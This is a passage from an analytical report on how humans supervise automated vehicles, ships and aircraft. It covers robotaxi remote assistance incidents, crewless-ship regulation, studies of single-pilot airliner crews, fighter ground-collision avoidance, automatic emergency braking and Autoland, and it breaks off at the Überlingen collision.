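The system also depends on the car recognising that it needs help. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

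The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane after a side impact. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

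No remote assistant could have prevented the second movement. At the highest speed it reached, the car would have needed about two seconds to cover 20 feet, and Waymo's agents take longer than that to answer a simple question. The software had also misinterpreted the situation, so it sent no request for help.

The failure continued in the control room and the company's offices, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published in January 2024. The car first sent a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Staff obtained a longer video overnight, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video, but a poor connection interfered with the picture, and staff did not mention the dragging. The law firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators,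 but did not find that executives had set out to deceive them.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

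A later collision shows a better division of work, in which the car reacted within a fraction of a second and a person made the decisions that could wait. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

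### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, then sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

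This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not explain the agent's mistake. Senator Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence. That looks unlikely, because the Waymo agents who hold Philippine licences work overseas, and its Michigan staff are not among them. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. If the agent saw them on the screen, it may have looked as though traffic was free to go.

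In most of the earlier accidents, a person failed to correct a machine, but in Austin a person's answer overrode the car's initially correct response. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but this protection is weakest for questions like the one in Austin. When the car's software can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, the car has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

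A wrong "No" is also far worse than a wrong "Yes", because it could kill a child rather than leave an empty car waiting behind a bus for perhaps a minute. Waymo could reasonably require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or make the car wait until the other vehicle moves. Waiting is safer, because a second agent looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

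A remote assistant's answer explains at most part of the problem. In December 2025, Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 cars because cars running it had passed stopped school buses. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. Investigators have not yet established how many of these cases involved advice from a remote assistant.

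### Ships with a control room ashore

The usual proposal for ships is a remote operations centre, where people ashore monitor several vessels and take control when needed. The EU-funded MUNIN project designed one between 2012 and 2015 for a cargo ship crossing the open ocean without a crew. One operator would monitor about six ships, with an experienced captain available for difficult cases. Unlike a Waymo agent, this operator has to keep watch and so faces the vigilance problem.

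The best-known vessel of this kind is Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship about 80 metres long. It carries fertiliser a few miles along the Norwegian coast, from a factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik. It entered service in 2022 with a crew aboard, and its owner planned to sail it without one after a two-year trial. People were still aboard when those two years ended, even though the ship repeats a short, sheltered route for a single company.

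An officer on a ship's bridge can feel the ship slam into waves, hear the engine labour and see a small boat that radar has missed. Prison and colleagues (2013) interviewed mariners about this feel for a vessel, which they called "ship sense". Someone ashore has to get the same information from instruments, and the designers must guess in advance what that person will need. The missing cues are like the force on the control column that the Asiana trainee didn't notice, but an operator ashore loses nearly all of them at once.

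In *From desk to field* (2015), Man and colleagues tested the MUNIN control centre in simulated scenarios and found that human-factors problems known from other automated systems could also be hazardous ashore. This is a useful warning, but these studies don't show how much worse people perform without motion, sound and a view. Measuring that would require comparable officers to handle the same emergencies on a moving bridge simulator and from a shore desk. Until someone runs that experiment on a reasonable scale, claims that cameras and sensors can replace the bridge rest mainly on judgement.

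In workshops with 59 specialists from shipping companies, insurers, government agencies and other organisations, participants raised concerns about trust without being asked about it, according to *Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft. The paper warns of complacency, and also of constant checking and interference by people who trust the ship too little. An operator who is watching six ships and keeps interfering with one neglects the other five.

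### Who is in command when nobody is aboard

At sea, the law has traditionally relied on the master, the officer in command of the ship. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announced a code for autonomous and remotely operated vessels that keeps this principle. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026).

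Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times and may work from a control centre ashore. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* (2026) adds that if any crew or other people are aboard, the master should be there too. The master therefore can't command from ashore while a few technicians stay aboard to look after the machinery.

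The code is voluntary for now. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, but Infomarine reports that the committee heard doubts about this timetable and a suggestion that 2036 would be more realistic. According to gCaptain, the issues that the IMO's review identified as unresolved include the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability. The voluntary code partly settles the master's legal role by specifying who is responsible. It is much harder to give a master ashore the information and control that would make this responsibility fair, especially when the data link fails.

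The training that control-centre staff will need is also unclear. Infomarine reports that national authorities "may" consider the existing international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping when they set requirements for these roles. A country could therefore set lower requirements. A control centre whose operators handle several types of ship could easily repeat the training gaps on Manawanui.

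Rules for remote staff who support road vehicles vary more. The US has no federal standards for these staff, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office has said he will introduce a bill covering where they work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead provides for licensed companies to take responsibility for vehicles with nobody in charge aboard.

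Holding the company responsible seems better for Waymo's kind of assistance. An agent who sees one car for ten seconds can't reasonably answer for its whole journey, and the company decides how much the agent sees and how many requests arrive. Holding a named individual responsible makes more sense for a crewless ship, because voyages last for days and one person can follow the vessel throughout. But that person needs the power to keep the ship in port when the communications link or the weather looks too poor.

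### When stopping and waiting is safe

The best argument for remote help is that the vehicle can stop and wait for it. A driver taking over from a Level 3 car may have ten seconds to understand moving traffic, while a remote agent helping a stationary robotaxi can take a minute, call a colleague or send somebody to the scene. This removes the deadline that makes most takeovers dangerous, and if the link fails, the car can pull over without human help. On city streets at moderate speeds, remote help seems clearly safer than asking a bored driver to intervene at once.

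Stopping to wait for help works only if the car can stop somewhere harmless. A robotaxi that waits in a narrow street can block a fire engine, and one that stops across a tram line or a railway crossing is in immediate danger. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, as the two Ford crashes showed. Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and only when a specially trained agent prompts it. Waymo told Senator Markey that it had never used the tool outside training, so there is little evidence of how well it works when traffic is approaching at 110 km/h.

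Half a second of delay matters much less at sea, since a ship at 12 knots covers only 3 metres in that time. Stopping is the greater problem because a large ship may take a mile or more to stop, and once its engine is off, it drifts with the wind and current. In heavy seas a ship without power can turn side-on to the waves and roll dangerously, so it needs working engines and active steering to stay safe.

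Suppose a crewless ship loses its engine five nautical miles from a reef and drifts towards it at 2 knots. The ship will reach the reef in two and a half hours. A 12-knot tug can get there in time only from within 30 nautical miles, and its crew must then get a line aboard in bad weather with nobody on the ship's deck to catch it. A crew on the ship might have repaired the engine or dropped an anchor by hand. The new IMO code addresses part of this problem. Infomarine reports that, under the code, crewless ships of any size should have emergency towing gear, and that people ashore or the ship itself must be able to release it if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

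It makes sense for crewless ships to start on short routes near harbours with tugs, such as Yara Birkeland's. On an ocean crossing, a ship has more time before a collision or grounding, but help may be days away. Before a ship sails without a crew, its operator should be able to show where it could wait safely at each stage of the voyage, and for how long, in the worst weather it is allowed to sail in.

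## The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls of an airliner in cruise

An airliner in cruise cannot stop and wait for help, so somebody who can fly it has to be close at hand. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot rest or sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would still work together for take-off, climb, descent and landing.

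Single-pilot flight, with only one pilot aboard from departure to arrival, is a separate, longer-term proposal. If the pilot at the controls collapses under eMCO, an alarm can wake a colleague, but on a single-pilot flight the aircraft would have to land itself or be landed by someone on the ground.

Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls, while the other pilot takes a toilet break or "controlled rest", which is a nap in the seat. European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. With eMCO, a flight that needs three pilots today might need only two.

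Airliner crews have already shrunk from four on the de Havilland Comet of 1952 to three on the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 and two on the Airbus A350 of 2015, according to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019). The radio operator and the flight engineer operated equipment, so better equipment could replace them. Much of the second pilot's job, however, is to check the first pilot, which is harder to automate.

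### What the second pilot does

| The second pilot's job | What a machine can do today | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks actions | Check some predictable entries and steps | A check on most decisions, and on unusual actions |
| Shares the workload | Fly the aircraft, list the steps for a failure | Help with a problem that no checklist covers |
| Notices fatigue or incapacity | Track eyelids, or ask the pilot to press a button | Reliable detection of a confused or partly impaired pilot |
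| Questions decisions | Compare airports by weather and runway length | Doubts about the pilot's whole reading of the situation |

Machines come closest to replacing the second pilot in sharing the workload. In simulator tests on the A350, the autopilot kept working after two hydraulic systems failed, and every lone pilot completed the immediate steps correctly. But three of the nine rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10, and one accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another alert.

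### The study for Europe's regulator

EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined how about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine fire, would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The manufacturers did not share details of their planned new cockpit systems, so the team could not judge how well those systems would work.

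A pilot notices fairly quickly when a colleague in the next seat becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacity, noticing took 90 seconds on average and four minutes at most. With only one pilot at the controls, cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they would then discover the problem after seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

A pilot's sudden, total collapse may be the easier case to handle. NLR's *Single-pilot cockpits for large commercial transports* cites an annual incapacitation rate of 0.25% among commercial pilots. If incapacitation is equally likely at any hour of the year, and each of the two pilots spends two and a half hours alone per flight, a lone pilot would be incapacitated on about one flight in 700,000. The newest generation of jets has 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. For incapacitation to raise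 that rate by no more than a tenth, the autopilot, the alarm and the woken pilot would together have to prevent a fatal accident in all but about one in 350 of these cases. That looks achievable when the pilot collapses, since the autopilot is already flying.

It is much harder to detect a pilot who is confused or half asleep but still pressing buttons. Rutten's team found no single instrument that could measure every form of impairment. In their survey, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other form.

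*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m., having slept less than four hours on average. Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Some moved less and made fewer calls than they wanted to because they were afraid of waking their colleague, although moving and making calls might have kept them alert.

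The researchers did not test a crew with both pilots awake throughout, and they did not allow coffee or food. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking, and earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. In three of the five crews, the lone pilot had to wake his colleague early, and an engine caught fire about four minutes later. These crews took an average of 1.0 minutes to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for about an hour. But one of the woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. The test was also fairly mild, because the woken pilots whose sleep the team could measure had been sleeping lightly.

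Some emergencies leave a sleeping pilot no time to wake up properly. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an A350 simulator on two events, a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. The pilot in command always rested first but did not sleep. After returning, he was not supposed to act or help make decisions until 15 minutes after he was called back.

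In 8 of the 18 runs, the flying pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return. The crew later changed the airport in 4 of those runs. The original choices were not necessarily bad, but one pilot had picked an airport without noticing that crosswinds had closed it. He found the mistake himself while explaining his plan to the returning captain, so part of a second pilot's value is that the first has to explain what he is doing.

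The returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, usually to help. The flying pilots were also reluctant to call for help. During the medical emergency, five of the nine waited until the fourth call from the cabin, when a doctor demanded an immediate diversion. Pilots said that waking a captain without good reason would be awkward, and that the pressure not to do so would be worse if the flight could not legally reach its destination without the planned rest.

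The team also raised the more basic problem that the lone pilot cannot leave the seat. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, but the test procedure allowed for two and a half hours alone.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as two-pilot flight. Their experiments could not show whether safety fell, because they were too small and had no two-pilot comparison. A better cockpit might fill some of the gaps, but the manufacturers have to show that it does, and withholding the details did not help them do so.

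EASA accepted the result. Its 2025 safety plan directed its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for ordinary two-pilot flights. In the longer term, the agency envisaged a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. It would consider allowing flights with fewer pilots only if experience on two-pilot flights showed a safety benefit. This order is sensible because a fatigue alarm that misses a sleeping pilot does much less harm when a colleague is in the next seat.

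### NASA's comparison of three kinds of crew

A NASA experiment by Bailey and colleagues (2017) included a two-pilot comparison. Werfelman (2018) reports in *Cutting Back?* that 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. They flew in pairs, in pairs with one pilot resting at first, or alone. The six simulated failures included false airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a rudder trim that moved by itself.

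Every flight landed safely. When something failed, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than the other crews, and they dropped tasks and made mistakes. Pairs also made errors, but they used checklists more accurately and flew more precisely.

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, details one failure, in which a broken shaft cut off a generator and the remaining generator could not carry the full electrical load. Six crews of each kind faced this failure.

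| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with the most important checklist | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Completed it before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average time before starting any checklist | about 100 seconds | 241 seconds | about 100 seconds |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The pairs did better, but with six crews in each group, a difference of two could easily be chance. The delay when one pilot was resting matters more for eMCO. The experimenters sent the resting pilot back after exactly two minutes, and all but one of the flying pilots waited for him before starting a checklist. In real operations, waiting for a sleeping colleague to recover fully could take far longer.

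The table also shows that pairs are fallible. A third of them never completed the most important checklist. When the cabin lost pressure, one of the two affected pairs put on oxygen masks, and none of the three lone pilots did.

The US pilots' union ALPA writes that this research concluded that single-pilot operations pose an unacceptable risk in an emergency. The participating pilots gave the rating "unacceptable", and the experiment did not measure an accident rate. They also rated flights with one pilot resting as unacceptable when something failed, although some thought planned rest could reduce fatigue. They were judging a present-day 737 cockpit, which Boeing designed for two people, so the results are little evidence of how a lone pilot would manage with equipment built for one.

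### Digital assistants

A digital cockpit assistant is software that monitors the flight and offers advice or takes over tasks. Pilots in the A350 tests wanted one that would recommend a diversion airport based on the weather, the runways and any faults in the aircraft. They also wanted the aircraft to send information about its faults directly to the tablet-style computer that calculates landing distance. Three of the nine crews left reverse thrust out of that calculation, perhaps by mistake. The result ruled out every nearby runway, so these crews accepted about an hour of extra flying with two hydraulic systems out. Having a second pilot did not prevent this, but software could have pointed out the missing setting.

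The Army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' experiment relied on automation more appropriately when they chose which tasks to hand over. But a tired pilot who chooses to consult an assistant might simply accept the airport it recommends, and then nobody has checked the software. The assistant would provide something closer to a colleague's check if the pilot chose an airport first and the assistant then looked for reasons against it, such as a closed runway. It could also ask the pilot to explain the plan aloud, since explaining it exposed the mistake about the closed airport. A fair test would give lone pilots each kind of assistant, include some wrong advice, and compare how many errors lone pilots and pairs caught.

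### Who gains from a smaller crew

According to ATI, a British body that supports aerospace research, the original motive for single-pilot airliners was financial, and fear of a pilot shortage became important later. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues argue that smaller crews could cut operating costs while keeping flights safe. Matessa worked for Rockwell Collins, which made cockpit electronics and could expect to sell more of them if electronics replaced pilots. In *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, Dubois reports that Airbus is making progress on the technology but that more safety experts now favour keeping two people on the flight deck.

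Proponents can also argue that eMCO gives pilots more chances to sleep before the landing, when they most need to be alert. Rutten's team agreed that pilots would have more chances to rest but could not say whether they would be less tired. One pilot's extra sleep could leave the other more tired.

The savings are uncertain. Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment and training. Regulators would probably have to let two pilots work longer flights before eMCO could replace a third pilot. The proposal would then depend on how well a pilot rests on board while a colleague flies alone. Some pilots in the A320 experiment found sleeping in the cockpit less restorative than normal crew rest.

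Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. IFALPA's *The Dangers of Reduced Crew Operations* (2020) lists the heavier workload and the loss of monitoring and cross-checking. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that safety tends to suffer when economic gain becomes the main goal. According to FLYER, the ECA took the EASA study as a sign that the idea had stalled for now. The unions represent people whose jobs are at stake, but their main objections match the gaps that Rutten's team found. Pilots in the A320 experiment also said that junior pilots would have fewer hours to learn beside an experienced colleague, and they raised the existing problem of skill decay.

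### Counting the errors that a colleague catches

Accident records understate the second pilot's value. They include crashes that a second pilot did not prevent, such as Asiana 214 and Air France 447, but seldom include flights on which one corrected a mistake. Kramer and colleagues point out that little or no quantitative data exists on how many accidents crews avert.

The observers whom airlines already place in cockpits could supply some of the missing numbers by recording who noticed each error. Suppose they watched 1,000 cruises and saw 300 errors, of which the pilots who made them corrected 200, their colleagues caught 80, and neither pilot noticed 20. Accident files could contain only errors from the last 20. Without the second pilot, up to 100 errors would go uncorrected, though the real number would be lower because some pilots would eventually notice their own mistakes. Researchers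 would also have to judge how many of the 80 could have caused harm, since a wrong radio frequency matters much less than a wrong altitude.

Airlines could start with controlled rest, when one pilot is already alone at the controls. They could use flight recorder data to check whether altitude errors, late responses to alerts or accidental autopilot disconnections are more common during these periods than during similar ones with two alert pilots. Crews choose quiet moments for rest, so the comparison would need to match flights by weather, traffic and time of day. It would also cover at most 45 minutes alone, whereas the pilots who stayed alone for the full two and a half hours in the A320 simulator were sleepiest in the second half.

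## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a machine that takes over only in an emergency

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, often with no one else aboard to notice. The US Air Force's F-16 carries software for this case, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. It does not intervene during the rest of the flight.

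Crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot has usually lost consciousness or lost track of which way is up. Earlier systems only gave a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and that a disoriented pilot may misread it or pull the wrong way.

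### How the system decides when to act

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and motion sensors locate the aircraft on the map, Air & Space Forces Magazine explains.
2. The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
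3. It compares this path with a profile of the highest ground ahead.
4. As the margin shrinks, two chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, and a warning sounds.
5. If the recovery path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the recovery.
6. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot has control again.

The path in the second step differs from the aircraft's present course, as a diagram in the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* shows. A fighter diving at a target is always on course to hit the ground, but it is in no danger while it has room to pull up.

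Treating the pull-out from a dive as roughly an arc of a circle gives an estimate of how long the system can wait. At speed *v*, with acceleration *a* towards the centre of the circle, the radius is *r* = *v*²/*a*. From a dive at angle *γ*, the aircraft loses a height of *r*(1 − cos *γ*) before it is level. In a 30° dive at 250 metres per second (900 km/h), gravity offsets about 1 g of a 5 g pull, which leaves about 4 g to curve the path. The radius is then about 1,590 metres and the height loss about 210 metres. The aircraft is sinking at 125 metres per second, so it must start to pull up at least 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit the ground.

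Height alone would therefore be a poor trigger. An F-16 can safely fly level at 150 metres over flat ground, but in this dive it can no longer pull up in time at 200 metres. The designers measured the margin in time. To find out how late the system should take over, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

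Suppose pilots in the dive above would pull up at about 400 metres, 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover. The system then has to start its recovery between 400 and 210 metres. If it starts higher, it interrupts a pilot who had the situation under control, and if it starts lower, the aircraft crashes. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget. It has to allow for errors in the map and the aircraft's position, and for the time the aircraft takes to roll level.

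The designers ranked three priorities: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision comes last because a system that caused crashes, or annoyed pilots until they switched it off, would save fewer people than one that missed a few emergencies. When the system stays inactive in a doubtful case, the pilot is no worse off than without it.

### Eleven or twelve aircraft saved

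Before the system entered service, testers flew it for 141 hours and through about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. The first credited save was over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

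One of the pilots was a foreign trainee who blacked out under high g-forces in 2016. His instructor, in another aircraft, saw his aircraft diving and radioed him to recover, but he could not hear. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how the trainee later met the engineers who had tested the system.

These saves are more convincing than most claims of prevented accidents because the system acts only when a crash is a second or two away. Without it, an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed, but a disoriented pilot might occasionally have pulled up in time anyway.

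The success rate is less certain. AFRL writes that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that figure is the share of past accidents that the designers expected it would have prevented. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* claims that deaths of this kind have fallen to zero on the F-16 since installation. If the system has succeeded 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 78% would be a great improvement on a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot hear.

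### What made test pilots trust it

The Air Force had been developing the system since at least 1983, and it met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). But Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on it, recalls in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that pilots asked to be taken out of the loop, because anyone with only a split second left to react has already misunderstood the situation. He found the flight-control specialists harder to persuade. Pilots may well have disagreed with one another, and some probably changed their minds over thirty years.

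Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and spoke with them in interviews lasting 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They did not want a machine interfering with a mission, and they became much more accepting once they believed it wouldn't. A recovery had to be late and hard, because a gentle pull-up would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still have a good reason to be descending.

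Trust also grew as pilots saw the system work in tests. The chevrons helped them anticipate a recovery, and the manoeuvre was familiar because pilots already learn to roll level and pull. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the explanations on the Army aviators' displays added to their workload. Following a running account of the automation's reasoning takes a pilot much more effort than reading two arrows that matter only near the ground.

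Test pilots, however, are unusual users. They know the engineers, they have watched the system recover the aircraft many times, and here they were recalling how their trust had developed. A companion study, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues), also looked at the pilots' culture and organisation, which an operational squadron may not share.

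Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. They do not report that either has happened.

Several features might explain why this arrangement works. The system has one narrow task, intervenes briefly, and seldom acts when it shouldn't. Nobody has to monitor it, and the pilot knows who has control. Other emergency systems have only some of these features, so comparing them helps to show which ones matter.

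### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also has one task and needs no monitoring. It applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not responded. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the US government, reported in January 2025 that AEB cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in 2015–2017 models and by 52% in 2021–2023 models. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%.

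These studies compare cars with and without the equipment, so differences between their drivers could affect the results. But several studies agree that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes, whereas Cicchino found no additional benefit from partial automation. Drivers don't have to do anything new with AEB, so its benefit doesn't depend on how well they monitor it.

Automatic emergency braking still misses about half of these crashes, partly because recognising a stopped car is harder than finding a mountain on a map. Suppose a driver passes 100,000 signs, bridges and parked cars for every real emergency. A system that misjudged one in 10,000 of them would brake needlessly ten times for every real emergency. Designers therefore require strong evidence before the car brakes. The NTSB found that in one of the BlueCruise crashes, the sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds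 before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger braking.

A US rule, FMVSS 127, sets a higher standard. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), in daylight and in darkness. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must come on, but the rule does not specify how much they must slow the car.

The NTSB calculated what such braking could have done in the San Antonio crash. A car at 62 mph needs to start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. If a car at 74 mph began braking at the same point, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. It would still be moving that fast because braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount of kinetic energy, which depends on the square of speed. Ignoring the moment the brakes take to build up force, the remaining speed is √(74² − 62²), or about 40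 mph. A study the NTSB cites put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most carmakers. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying it to September 2031. Despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. In the agency's early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

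Nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB, so the dispute is about how well it must perform. The main US carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since that February, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the association considers avoiding every collision up to 62 mph unrealistic and argues that cars built to do it would brake erratically. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and cost $354 million a year, with benefits far above the cost. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

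The carmakers' concern about false braking is reasonable. Lorry drivers describe AEB reacting to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a bend, and US investigators are examining complaints that some Freightliner lorries braked with nothing in the way, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. That violates the first of the F-16 designers' priorities, because a lorry stopped in its lane is a hazard. But the concern applies mostly to the hardest conditions in the rule, so NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for the speeds and lighting that current cars handle well and delay only the rest.

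### An aircraft that lands itself

An automatic emergency takeover can last much longer than the F-16's pull-up, which takes a few seconds. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system for light aircraft that the FAA first approved in 2020, is meant for flights where the pilot has collapsed. A passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself, for example after the cabin loses pressure. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. This can take twenty minutes or more.

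The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland engaged. Its automated radio calls announced that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They could have switched the system off, but they were in cloud over mountains, with ice around, and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they chose to leave it on and monitor it. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

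One landing with two capable pilots aboard is little evidence of reliability, but it suggests that a long intervention can work if the person and the machine never share control. The operator described the system as all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not take over the radio or choose the airport without also flying the plane. This was inconvenient, but it left no doubt about who was flying. The false report of an incapacitated pilot did no harm because it led controllers to clear the way.

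A similar system on an airliner could rescue a flight whose only pilot had collapsed. It would help much less with the confused or half-asleep pilot who worried Rutten's team, because such a pilot might switch it off.

### Überlingen: two sets of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their systems coordinate by exchanging signals, then instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves.

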